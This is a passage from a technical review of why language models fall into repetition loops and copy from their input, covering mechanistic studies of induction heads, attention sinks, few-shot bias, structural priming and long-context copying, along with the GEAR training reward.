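A remedy for loops would be much safer if loops and useful repetition used different parts of the network. Some researchers have looked for such a difference with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that learn to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues found features that they could stimulate to induce repetition or deactivate to reduce it.

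*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports the same two effects in Qwen3-8B, so the evidence that these features influence loops is causal. The researchers found that the same features were involved in both endless and ordinary repetition, though they had expected different ones. They therefore decided not to train the model to suppress these features, since that might have left it less able to repeat things when it should.

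*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026), by contrast, linked uncontrolled repetition to changes in layers 0 to 3 of three models, and benign repetition to changes in layers 9 to 18. Suppressing all attention output in the early layers limited uncontrolled repetition with fewer side effects than suppressing single heads, so no single head seems to be responsible in those layers.

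The two results may describe different faults. The Qwen researchers collected cases in which the model fell into a loop spontaneously, while the other study used prompts designed to cause uncontrolled repetition. Such prompts may affect the early layers in ways that spontaneous loops don't. Until someone applies both methods to the same loops, we can't safely assume that a remedy can remove loops without also removing refrains and table labels.

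### Heads that favour any word already seen

Induction promotes "auk" only when the word before it recurs. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found a simpler effect that they call contextual entrainment, in which a word becomes more likely merely because it has occurred in the context. When they put the random word "Promotion" before "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the model became more likely to answer "Promotion". The effect appeared in GPT-2 XL and in four Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters.

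These words typically began with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context raised it by a factor of 10 to 100. Even a hundredfold increase from 0.001 gives a probability of only about 0.1, so entrainment alone will seldom make a model copy a word under greedy decoding. It could still determine which word the model picks when the leading candidates have similar probabilities. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so the effect depends on the context's meaning as well as its words.

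To locate the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Niu and colleagues trained an on-off switch for each head. The training rewarded a wider gap between the scores of the correct answer and the distracting word, and it penalised switching off more heads. For questions about capital cities, this method selected 36 heads to switch off. On questions not used to train the switches, the distracting word ranked about 38th on average among the model's predictions when the context contained distracting text. Switching off the 36 heads lowered it to about 1,290th, close to its average of 1,757th without the distracting text.

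This is good causal evidence, and the side effects were small. Accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by no more than about three percentage points. But the prompts were short, and the test measured only the next word, so it doesn't show that the same heads lead a model to copy long passages. The set of heads also varied with the type of question, from 30 heads for national languages to 110 for products and their makers, so there would be no single set to remove for a mixed document such as an encyclopedia.

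Wang and colleagues, Doan and colleagues, and Niu and colleagues all intervened on models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. Their results show that particular parts of those models contribute to copying and loops, but not that the same share of heads, or the same layers, would matter in a much larger model.

### Prompted copying and spontaneous loops

Identical loops can arise in different ways. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared two of these ways in three Pythia models, mainly one with 1.4 billion parameters. They gave the model the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue greedily. It began repeating itself in 82% of cases. For each of these spontaneous loops, they built a second prompt containing only the repeated passage, written twice. The model continued both prompts with the same words, so any difference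 had to be in how it produced them.

The first difference was in the model's confidence in the repeated words. In the spontaneous loops, it assigned them high probabilities from the first cycle. With the prompts built from copies, the probabilities started much lower and rose steeply once the passage had occurred twice. Part of this gap comes from how Mahaut and Franzon selected the cases. They chose the spontaneous cases because the model's top choices formed a loop, so those words were bound to be fairly probable. They did not select the first copy in the other prompts this way.

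They also compared the attention heads by training a mapping that converts each head's output into a prediction about the next word, then checking whether that prediction favoured continuing or breaking the loop. One head favoured the loop strongly only in the spontaneous cases, and another only in the prompted ones. Two heads favoured it in both, but in the spontaneous cases they reached full strength only after about two cycles. Most other heads also favoured the loop somewhat in the spontaneous cases, while in the prompted cases most were close to neutral and a few favoured breaking it.

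Mahaut and Franzon infer that a spontaneous loop starts through the combined effect of many heads. Once the text contains two copies, the copying heads have something to match and start contributing too. The inference is plausible, but they based it on the heads' outputs and didn't ablate any heads. It may also depend on model size, because the same two heads dominated in both conditions in their 70-million-parameter model. They had to run the 6.9-billion-parameter model at reduced numerical precision, which makes its results less certain.

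They intervened only on decoding, giving the model prompts that already contained several cycles and using top-p sampling instead of greedy decoding. Prompted loops mostly continued with the same words, even at high thresholds, while spontaneous loops varied more in what they repeated. This supports the idea of two processes, but it could also reflect the difference in probabilities, because sampling has less effect when one word is far more likely than the rest.

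*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar division. One mechanism is a dedicated copying circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The other is a fallback in which attention collapses onto tokens with little information, such as line breaks. This fallback can sustain a loop even when the prompt contains no repetition. The survey associates high confidence with the copying circuit, but Mahaut and Franzon found higher initial confidence in the spontaneous loops, so confidence does not reliably indicate which mechanism is at work.

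If there are two mechanisms, weakening induction heads should work best against copying from the input and against loops that have already repeated a few times. It would do less to prevent the first cycles of a spontaneous loop, and the GPT-2 results suggest it could even encourage them. An index or a log of past actions may contain repeated material from the start, so the copying heads could act immediately. Some remedies don't require choosing particular heads. For example, LoopGuard, by Xu and colleagues, alters the key-value cache instead.

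### Long runs of a single token

Repetition can also make a model stop repeating. When a user asks a model to repeat one word, it can fail and drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to attention sinks. The first token of a text usually serves as the sink, and the paper describes this as crucial for fluent output.

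Identical tokens cause trouble because a head's output is only a weighted average of values. If every token is the same, every value in the first layer is the same vector *v*, provided that the values contain no information about position, as in many current models. The weights add up to one, so the output is

Σᵢ weightᵢ v = v

whatever the weights are. Every position therefore receives the same result as the first one, and the next layer again starts with identical values. The model loses the means of telling the first token from the rest.

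Measurements on two models are consistent with this. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B and BLOOM read a run of one repeated token, the internal measurements that normally distinguish the sink became nearly uniform across positions, so every position in effect behaved like a sink. These measurements are correlational, but Yona and colleagues stopped the drift by making a targeted change to the circuit behind the sinks, without harming the model's overall performance. This is evidence that the disrupted circuit causes the failure.

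Wang and colleagues gave their models a similar task. The models usually repeated the word too many times, but often stopped early when it was rare. Both faults can occur because induction heads promote another copy, while a long run of copies gradually disrupts the attention sink. Neither study establishes which effect is stronger at a given length.

The drift is less likely to affect an index or a table, because each entry contains several different tokens and their values no longer average out to the same vector. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) compared runs of a single repeated token with patterns that contained distinct tokens, at lengths from 16 to 256 tokens. The two differed in how strongly the first position acted as a sink at every length, with one exception at the shortest, where the test was least strict.

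## Does a repeated format have the effect when the words differ?

The experiments so far mostly repeated a passage word for word. Indexes, tables and logs usually repeat their punctuation and layout on every line, while the names and numbers change. When researchers repeat only part of a line, the model becomes more likely to produce that part with each copy, much as it does with a whole sentence. There is less evidence that a repeated format also makes a model repeat the parts that change. The clearest evidence comes from prompts in which one value already appears in a given position more often than the others.

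### An index, slot by slot

Suppose a model is continuing the bird index and has just written "Dunlin, 38". The next line needs a name, a comma, a page number and a line break. The comma and the line break are almost certain. The name and the number should differ from the line above, but they might not. The table uses invented numbers to show the chance that each later token matches the one in the line above.

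| Next token | If the model has moved on to "Egret" | If it has written "Dunlin" again |
|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Page number | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Line break | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Name on the line after | 0.002 | 0.40 |

At the start of a line, the most recent tokens are a page number and a line break. In an index that hasn't started repeating, that page number is usually new, so an induction head that matches both tokens has nothing to copy. A head that matches only the line break spreads its attention over every name in the index. Neither head makes "Dunlin" much more likely than the other names, and the alphabetical order makes it less likely.

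Now suppose that sampling picks "Dunlin" a second time anyway. The number after the first "Dunlin" was 38, so 38 becomes the likely next token, and the line break follows as usual. For the first time, the text just before the next name, "Dunlin, 38" and a line break, has an earlier match. "Dunlin" followed that match, so the model can copy it again. Because one name was repeated, the model now has an earlier example to copy for both the name and the number, and it has gone from following a template to looping.

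With these numbers, the chance that a line of a healthy index repeats the one above is 0.002 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.0018. After one repeat, the chance of another is 0.40 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.35, 200 times higher. The format makes this loop harder to leave, though it doesn't start it, because an index line can realistically change direction only at the name or the number, while a sentence of prose can do so at almost any word.

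Even if the chance of repeating the previous name is only 0.002 on each line, a model that writes 300 lines has a 45% chance of doing so at least once. A top-p cut-off will often exclude such an unlikely name, but if a repeat does occur, the cut-off can keep the model stuck in the loop.

One slot can also get stuck on one value while the others keep changing, as in "Egret, 38", "Fulmar, 38", "Grebe, 38". The page numbers are then useless, but a detector that looks for repeated lines would miss the fault because no line repeats.

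### Repeating some tokens and replacing the rest

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, studied partial repetition in the older OPT and LLaMA models. They first tested repetition of whole sentences. As LLaMA-7B received more copies of "Answer is A", the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats strongly raised the average probability of test sentences in all 11 models, which ranged from 125 million to 65 billion parameters.

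The probability of random token strings also rose from near 0 to near 1 with repetition. Improbable sentences had gained less in the smaller model that Xu and colleagues tested. Yan and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of training data may explain the difference. Their result partly answers an earlier objection to the idea that models treat a repeat as evidence about the kind of document, since that idea predicts strong reinforcement even for nonsense.

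They then kept some tokens of a random sentence and put new random tokens in the other positions of each copy. One of their illustrations is "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". They made the replacements token for token, so every copy had the same length. For *K* kept tokens and *n* earlier copies, they measured

average probability = (1 ÷ K) Σ P(kept token | n earlier copies, current copy so far)

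Even when only one token stayed the same, it became more likely over 20 copies. When two neighbouring tokens were kept, their probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies. When other tokens separated the two, it rose only to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. Keeping four tokens instead of two strengthened the effect, and so did using a larger model, especially for separated tokens.

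In an index of bird names, the line break and the comma repeat in every entry, while the name between them changes. The experiment suggests that the line break can help a model predict the comma even when the name hasn't appeared before. But the gap was the same length in every copy of a given test sentence, whereas bird names vary in length.

The experiment changed the words while holding length and the constant positions fixed, which is the right comparison for a repeated format. The bigger limitation, though, is that its average covers only the kept tokens. In the index, that average would show that the comma becomes more likely, but not whether "Dunlin" does.

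When the researchers prevented each token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the one just before it, reinforcement of neighbouring tokens fell by a factor of ten. This is consistent with an induction circuit, which needs an attention head in an earlier layer to record what preceded each token. It also suggests that the same mechanism supports both exact copying and repeating a format.

A model could learn this behaviour partly from Wikipedia. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. That count includes words that recur because of the topic, such as "auk" in an article about auks, so it doesn't isolate the influence of parallel structures in training data.

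### Why different values protect a slot

Yan and colleagues describe a prediction as the combined result of many links between pairs of tokens, each of which grows stronger when the pair recurs. In their example, the context contains "A B C D", "A b C D" and "a B C D", and the model must complete "A b C". The link from A to D has occurred twice, the link from b to D once, and the link from C to D three times, so all three favour D.

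If the three sequences end in D, E and F instead, C has been followed once by each, so it doesn't predict one over the others. The same is true of page numbers in an index, where the comma has been followed by 14, 22, 31 and 38, once each. Varied content therefore protects against repetition in that slot, even when the format around it is perfectly regular.

This account also predicts that the protection should weaken when one value is much more common than the others. In a table where 30 of 40 rows have "Norway" in the country column, the link from the separator to "Norway" is much stronger than the others. The model may then write "Norway" in a row where it's wrong. This error is harder to detect than a loop, because many of the repeated values are correct.

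The letter example is only an illustration, and real models use meaning as well as pairs of tokens. Yan and colleagues tested the prediction by controlling how often one answer appeared in the prompts.

### Help and harm in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt gives a model several solved examples before a new question. The examples share labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" but differ in content, so the prompt is structured much like an index. The repeated format is usually helpful in such a prompt.

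Yan and colleagues showed this using MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They replaced the questions and the text of the options in the examples with random tokens, but kept the option letters, the label "Answer:" and the final answers. LLaMA-65B remained just as likely to reply with one of the letters A to D. When they instead replaced the option letters and the label with equivalents that varied between examples, such as Roman numerals and "Solution", the model became much less likely to do so.

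The equivalents mean the same as the originals, so this comparison changes little besides the format, and the fall is mainly due to the format no longer being constant. The effect is also desirable, because a user who asks a multiple-choice question wants a letter rather than a paragraph.

They found a similar effect with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each example contained the phrase "Let's think step by step." on its own line, which made the model more likely to write the phrase before its own solution. Masking the line break before the phrase removed almost all of that increase, so a line break with no meaning of its own can trigger a whole sentence that is repeated across the examples. Masking the questions also made the phrase less likely, perhaps because school problems resemble one another even when their details differ.

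The harm appears when the same value fills a slot in most of the examples. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B five examples and varied how many had the answer D. They also swapped the text of the options so that D was correct in those examples. The table shows the model's accuracy on new questions.

| Examples with answer D | Accuracy when D is correct | Accuracy when A, B or C is correct |
|---|---|---|
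| 25% | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 61.6% | 63.9% |
| 75% | 66.9% | 62.3% |
| 100% | 77.2% | 58.1% |

The model became more likely to answer D whether or not D was correct, which helped on some questions and hurt on others. Because the four answers were equally common in the test, overall accuracy barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.8%, so that score alone would not have revealed the shift.

The number of examples and the format stayed the same, and the wording barely changed, so this is good evidence that a model can become more likely to fill a slot with a value that has often appeared there. However, even when all five examples had the answer D, the model still answered 58% of the other questions correctly, because each question contained evidence about its own answer. A model continuing an index has no such evidence about the next page number unless it also has the book, so a frequent number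 may influence it more. But five examples are too few to predict what happens after hundreds of lines.

An irrelevant phrase can have a similar effect. Yan and colleagues added a polite sentence, such as "Looking forward to your choice.", just before "Answer:" in the examples whose answer was D. They then added the same sentence to all the test questions, whatever the correct answer, to see whether it made the model choose D more often. With two examples, the sentence raised accuracy on D questions from 60.0% to 64.1% and lowered accuracy on the other questions from 64.6% to 62.6%. With five examples, the rise was about two points and the fall about one, so this cue was much weaker than a slot that always contained the same answer.

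### Repeating the form of a sentence

The few-shot experiments repeated labels and line breaks exactly, but a grammatical form can recur without such markers. After hearing "The woman gave the book to the man", people are more likely to say "The student sent the letter to the teacher" than "The student sent the teacher the letter". Psychologists call this structural priming. Researchers have studied it in neural language models since at least 2019, according to the literature review in *Towards Human Cognition* (2025).

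Most of that work compared the probabilities that models gave to finished sentences. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, let models write the sentences themselves. They used seven models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, none trained to follow instructions. Each model read a sentence, called the prime, and then completed a fragment such as "The student sent the".

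The prime was either prepositional, as in "someone gives a book to a man", or double-object, as in "someone gives a man a book". The two forms can describe the same event and differ by only one word, so comparing them comes close to changing the form alone. In the main test, the prime and the fragment shared almost no words, and Pucci and colleagues excluded pairs of verbs with similar meanings.

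The study compared the completions with three baselines. In the first, the fragment had no prime, and in the second, the prime was an unrelated kind of sentence such as "Roger is lucky." The third, which was the hardest to beat, used a prime in the opposite form, which also described someone giving something but in a different word order. Models completed fragments in a given form most often after a prime in that form. The advantage over the first two baselines was statistically significant in every model and for both forms.

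The size of the effect depends on the measure. Matching primes added the most percentage points to the prepositional form, which the models already preferred, but the rarer double-object form showed the larger proportional increase over the hardest baseline. The models therefore kept their initial preference even when a prime pushed them towards the other form.

An automatic classifier identified the forms, which makes the results somewhat uncertain. It agreed with human labels on 86% to 90% of completions from the three models the researchers checked, but only 50% to 72% of the completions it labelled prepositional were actually prepositional. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the same pattern appeared in all seven models.

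Pucci and colleagues found that completions that matched the form of the prime also shared more words with it than completions that didn't. In Phi-2, one of the models, the average BLEU score between prime and completion was 6.7 for matching completions and 4.3 for the others.

This correlation is weak evidence that form causes copying. Two prepositional sentences will usually share "to", whatever they are about, and two sentences about giving will have similar meanings. Some of the extra overlap therefore follows from the shared form. Pucci and colleagues say that their results don't show the direction of the influence.

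Models matched the form of the prime more often when the fragment reused a noun from it, as in "gave a toy to a man. The man sent the". The increase was consistent across all seven models for the double-object form, but in one model it wasn't statistically reliable for the prepositional form. In this condition, completions that matched the prime's form also reused more of its words than completions in other forms did. In Phi-2, the matching completions had a BLEU score of 10.1, compared with 5.1 for the others.

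In the index, this would mean that a copied name makes the model more likely to keep to the format, and keeping to the format may make further copying more likely. The experiment supports the first effect better than the second. It also used a single prime and only one family of English sentences, so it doesn't show how either effect grows over a long document.

### When the format isn't the only difference

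Evidence from practical tasks is harder to interpret, because the regular inputs differ from the irregular ones in other ways. For example, Chen and Wang found higher loop rates for structured output, but they used different prompts for prose and structured text, so the content changed along with the format.

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, report a much sharper contrast. To study why models invent figures in financial summaries, they trained Mistral-7B further on synthetic financial texts and then asked it to summarise 160 synthetic inputs and 80 excerpts from real company filings. One version, trained on 3,500 texts in a uniform style, repeated the same sentence pattern until it reached the length limit on 27 of 27 synthetic inputs, but it seldom did so on the real excerpts.

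The count comes from an informal inspection of the outputs and covers only some of the synthetic inputs. The model's training is also a simpler explanation for the result than the regularity of the input. The synthetic inputs closely resembled the texts Li and Liu had trained the model on. They argue that the model had learned the sentence pattern of those texts too well without learning when to stop.

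Two comparisons support their explanation. The original model and a version trained on only 1,000 of the synthetic texts didn't show this fault, so synthetic input wasn't enough to cause it. The synthetic tables were also shorter than the narrative inputs, with a median of 38 tokens compared with 87. But length probably doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the looping cases included synthetic narratives as well as tables.

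Most of the repeated material was accurate. The model copied figures from the input and then got stuck repeating them. The version trained on 1,000 texts instead filled a standard financial summary with the same few invented figures. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of its summaries and "USD 3.3 billion" in 37%, whatever the input was about.

In one case, the input included a 142% rise in data-centre revenue but no amounts of money. The model's summary gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million. It had the right form for a financial summary, but the content of nearly every slot was wrong. Unlike the number 38 in the frozen index, these values hadn't occurred earlier in the context. Li and Liu conclude that the model had memorised them, so a slot can freeze without any repetition in the input.

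Medical templates can lose information in a related way. *TEMPLAR* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds templates for radiology reports and fills them in from free text. Each slot has a name, a type and a set of possible values. A model might reduce "a 2.1-cm spiculated lesion in the right upper lobe" to "present", which discards the lesion's size, shape and location.

Hu and colleagues therefore have the system find slots where detailed descriptions repeatedly become generic values and add instructions about which details to preserve there. This addresses a weakness of templates, but it isn't evidence that a repeated format causes repetition. The value "present" may recur simply because it's often true and the template offers it as an option.

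### Do models damage repetitive documents more?

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on editing documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes, music notation and computer code. The models had less trouble with regular documents, the opposite of what we would expect if regular input usually led to copying errors.

Each test consisted of an edit and its reverse. In one, a model split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merged them back in date order. A perfect model would end with the original ledger. A program written for each kind of document scored the result by comparing it with the original. After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the models had lost half of the content on average, and the best three had lost about a quarter.

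Models scored higher on repetitive documents with a dense structure, such as descriptions of molecules and records of chess games, than on documents with a rich vocabulary that seldom repeats. Python code was the only kind of document on which most models still scored at least 98% after all 20 edits. This is good evidence against a general rule that repeated structure makes models unreliable.

One likely reason is that editing requires a lot of accurate copying. A model that rewrites a ledger must reproduce most of its lines, and a predictable format gives it fewer chances to make a mistake. The mechanism that can keep a model in a loop would then help, because the task supplies the next line to copy.

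The comparison isn't a controlled test of format, because Python differs from fiction in far more than its repetitiveness. Models have probably had more practice with Python, and Laban and colleagues note that models tend to do best in fields where a program can check the answer during training. The scoring programs may also differ in strictness. A fairer comparison would present the same records as a table and as sentences of similar length, and ask for the same edits.

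The scores also measure damage of any kind, and loops are only a small part of that. Laban and colleagues used separate labels for duplicated content and for text completed from a template, but their totals combine both with seven other kinds of corruption, such as invented content and wrong calculations. A high average score for chess records doesn't rule out an occasional loop.

They also found that repeating the same edit and its reverse caused less damage than varying the edits. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 out of 100 with one repeated pair of instructions and 66.9 with varied ones. Three other models showed gaps of about the same size. This is consistent with self-reinforcement because every edit took place in a new session. The model received only the current document and one instruction, so copies of its own work could not build up in the context.

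## Do models copy more as the input grows longer?

Models copy more as the input grows longer in at least one kind of task. But a longer index usually has more entries as well as more tokens, so the extra copying could come from the added regularly structured text rather than from length itself.

Fang and colleagues made the most direct measurements. They gave seven reasoning models the scattered arithmetic problems mentioned earlier, which come from the GSM-Infinite benchmark and take 10 to 20 steps each. They varied the amount of filler, which consists of irrelevant numerical descriptions, to produce inputs of about 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

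The three-word overlap rate between the models' written working and the input rose with input length in all seven models. Between the shortest and longest inputs, it rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that copied least. Chance matches could explain part of this rise, but they could hardly explain the ten-word overlap rate, which reached 52.7% for Qwen3.5-9B at 64,000 tokens.

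Fang and colleagues set the length themselves, so this is good evidence that adding the filler increased copying, but it doesn't show which property of the filler was responsible. *GSM-Infinite* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists "hard-to-distinguish noise" as a requirement for a good test. An input eight times as long therefore has roughly eight times as many entries that resemble the evidence. The model has more passages to rule out, and its induction heads have more places to find a match.

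### Does copying cause wrong answers?

The link between copying and accuracy is less certain, because here the researchers only observed how much the models copied. The table shows their total counts for DeepSeek-V3.2 on 64,000-token inputs.

| Ten-word overlap rate | Runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 208 | 55% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 721 | 64% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 105 | 11% |
| 0.6 or more | 16 | 0% |

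When copying exceeds 0.4, accuracy falls sharply and the model's working grows from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. Below 0.4, though, runs with more copying were more accurate. Only 121 of the 1,050 runs exceed 0.4, and they account for less than a quarter of the wrong answers, so most of the model's errors must have another explanation. If those 121 runs had been as accurate as the rest, overall accuracy would have risen from 56% to 62%.

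Difficult problems might cause both copying and errors. Fang and colleagues checked this by grouping the problems by number of steps, and accuracy fell sharply above 0.4 in every group. But two problems with the same number of steps can differ in how hard the relevant facts are to find. A model that can't find them may keep transcribing the input, in which case the copying results from the failure.

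The token limit also complicates the comparison. For two of the Qwen models, most runs with high overlap hit the limit before finishing, so they counted as wrong even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Some of those runs may have been stuck in loops, which can also produce a high overlap rate.

When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly, it copied more from the key evidence and less from the distractors. Five of the six other models also copied more selectively in their correct answers. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, which copied so little that the comparison was less informative. Fang and colleagues therefore attribute the errors to indiscriminate copying.

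The comparison can't establish that conclusion, though it is plausible. A model that correctly identifies which facts matter will tend both to copy those facts and to answer correctly, so selective copying could be a result of good reasoning without contributing to it. Training a model to copy more selectively is a better test of whether doing so helps reasoning.

### Rewarding selective copying

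Fang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The usual score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Their method, GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), adds a bonus for copying evidence and a penalty for copying distractors:

R = accuracy + α × (overlap with evidence) − β × (overlap with distractors)

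The reward uses three-word windows, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3. Windows that occur in both the evidence and the distractors don't count towards the penalty. For a correct answer with an evidence overlap of 0.3 and a distractor overlap of 0.2, the reward is 1 + 0.03 − 0.06, or 0.97. If the distractor overlap rises to 0.6, the reward falls to 0.85. Correctness therefore still affects the reward far more than what the model copied.

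The method needs training problems with known evidence. For ordinary documents, the researchers picked one to three short passages, then had a language model write a question that could be answered from those passages. The rest of the document served as distractors. Adding problems from GSM-Infinite and a set of fictional encyclopedias brought the total to 3,200 examples.

Fang and colleagues trained three Qwen3.5 models and tested them on five other benchmarks. Compared with training on accuracy alone, GEAR raised the average score by 1.5 to 2.8 points on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and by 2.1 to 4.6 points on inputs of up to 128,000. The researchers infer that GEAR is more valuable for longer inputs, but the longer set includes a benchmark that the shorter set doesn't. On the four benchmarks that both sets share, two of the models still gained more with the longer inputs, while the 27-billion-parameter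 model gained 0.9 points with the longer inputs and 1.5 with the shorter ones.

The parts of the reward worked only in combination. These are the average scores of the 9-billion-parameter model at up to 32,000 tokens:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 68.7 |
| Accuracy only | 78.5 |
| Accuracy and evidence bonus | 73.4 |
| Accuracy and distractor penalty | 72.0 |
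| Full GEAR | 81.3 |

Using only the reward for copying or only the penalty did worse than using neither. This supports the view that what a model copies matters more than how much. The researchers think the penalty alone also discouraged useful copying, though they don't report overlap rates for that version.

GEAR reduced copying in the 35-billion-parameter model. On Ruler, a synthetic retrieval benchmark, three-word overlap fell to 27.0%, compared with 35.7% after training on accuracy alone. The working also became about a quarter shorter. But less copying didn't always bring a higher score. On LongBench-v2, which tests comprehension of real documents, the version with only the evidence bonus copied more than full GEAR (28.5% compared with 22.6%) but scored slightly higher (62.1 compared with 61.3).

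One example from Ruler shows that reducing copying may not prevent loops. The task was to find the three most common words in a long list of nonsense words. The original model copied the list until it had used all 16,384 permitted tokens, with an overlap rate of 97.6%. The model trained on accuracy alone copied none of the list, but repeated one candidate word until it reached the same limit. The GEAR model answered correctly after 2,920 tokens.

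### Repeating items from a long list

A model can also repeat part of its input when the user has asked for something new. In *Attention Overflow*, Sileo (2024) gave models a shuffled list with one item missing, such as the numbers 1 to 1,024, and asked for that item. The repetition rate is the share of answers that were already on the list. A second version used the films that a real person had watched.

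The six models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, began to suggest items already on the list at around 100 entries. On lists of numbers, most did fairly well below 128 entries, and all repeated items much more often above 256. These models date from mid-2024, so the thresholds are mainly of historical interest. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify what is missing from a long text, and shows that they are worse at this than at identifying what is present. This skill is related but doesn't involve suggesting a new item.

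The rise in Sileo's repetition rate doesn't necessarily mean that long lists make models copy. If a list contains 15 of the numbers from 1 to 16, a random guess in that range has a 94% chance of repeating a listed number. With 1,023 of 1,024 numbers listed, the chance is 99.9%. A model that guesses because it can't work out the answer will therefore almost always seem to be copying. Film suggestions have a similar problem, because a longer viewing history includes more of the films that a model is likely to recommend anyway.

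Sileo also asked Llama-3-8B whether a particular number was on the list. For lists of fewer than 1,024 items, the model answered about 75% of these questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Sileo suggests that finding a new item is harder than checking a named one because the model has to compare each candidate with the whole list at once, but didn't examine the attention heads to test this.

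Further training on lists of fewer than 256 numbers improved results on similar lists, but not on longer lists or lists of other kinds of item.

### The effect of position and distance

A longer input also puts more text between an earlier passage and the place where the model is writing. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of position separately from meaning by building prompts from random tokens. One token, the anchor, appeared several times in each prompt and again at the end. They measured the next-token probability of each token that had followed an earlier anchor, averaged over 5,000 prompts.

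In all seven models, the tokens that had followed an anchor were more likely to come next than the other tokens around them. The effect of position varied by model, with no general tendency for copying to become stronger or weaker with distance. Mistral-7B favoured tokens near the end of the prompt, Falcon3-Mamba-7B favoured those near the beginning, and the preference of Gemma-2-9B changed with the number of anchors.

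Each earlier continuation was less likely when the prompt had more anchors. In Qwen2.5-7B, the highest probabilities were around 0.05 or above with three anchors and below 0.001 with 40. This fits the earlier account of index entries, in which many different page numbers compete to follow a comma. However, the extra anchors also lengthened the prompt from about 34 tokens to 441, so the drop could come from the number of anchors, the prompt's length, or both.

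In another test, the prompt contained five short sequences, each with a unique cue, the shared anchor and a unique target, in that order. About 200 random tokens separated one sequence from the next. When the prompt ended with one of the cues and the anchor, the four transformer models usually gave the matching target the highest probability. The other targets also became somewhat more likely, because they had followed the same anchor. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the correct target's probability was generally highest when its sequence was near the end of the prompt.

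Those models may therefore be less likely to copy a passage when it is further back. That would be evidence against the idea that a longer input makes every passage in it more likely to be copied, though these prompts had only about 1,000 tokens. A longer input could still increase the total amount of copying because it contains more passages to copy.

Wang also tried to separate the effects of length and repetition in the experiment where many copies of a word eventually made it less likely to fill a blank in the next clause. Replacing 30 copies with the same amount of random text reduced the word's probability to below 0.001 in four models. This is unsurprising because the prompt no longer contained the word. A more informative test would keep three copies and add enough other text to match the length of 30 copies.

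### Regular input of a fixed length

Regular structure can make copying less accurate even when length stays the same. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings made up of two symbols and to convert lists of measurements into Python lists. The models made errors on inputs well within their context limits, and their accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%.

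The researchers had chosen inputs for their many repeated parts. To isolate the effect of this repetition, they made strings of exactly 1,000 tokens by repeating a block of 4 to 10 tokens, then changed some tokens at random. With an eight-token block, changing 5% of tokens leaves about 66% of the blocks intact, while changing 1% leaves about 92%. The three models in this test copied the whole string correctly less often when more blocks remained intact.

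Wen and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like an induction head finds many matches in a regular string and may continue from the wrong one. To support this, they trained small models with each token's position given as a row and a column, so that the token to copy was always in the same column of the previous row. One-layer models trained this way perfectly copied strings up to 1,000 times longer than those they were trained on.

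The test measures failure to copy on request, so it doesn't show that regular input causes unwanted copying. But it suggests how a model could lose its place in an index and return to an earlier entry. It also shows that a fall in accuracy on long, regular inputs can't be attributed to length alone.

### Long input that the model doesn't need

If length itself caused copying, a long, irrelevant text should cause it too. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before mathematical problems, about the length of the longest inputs used by Fang and colleagues. All five models tested wrote less working with the plays than without them. On olympiad problems, the average fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 24,180 to 11,876 for gpt-oss-120b.

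Rodionov and colleagues didn't measure overlap, but in the working that Qwen3-32B produced on a set of easier problems, they found only brief mentions of the plays, such as a remark that *Coriolanus* had nothing to do with the geometry. Two models were also tested with mathematical lemmas and proofs in place of the plays, and their working still became shorter, so the unfamiliar subject doesn't explain the result.

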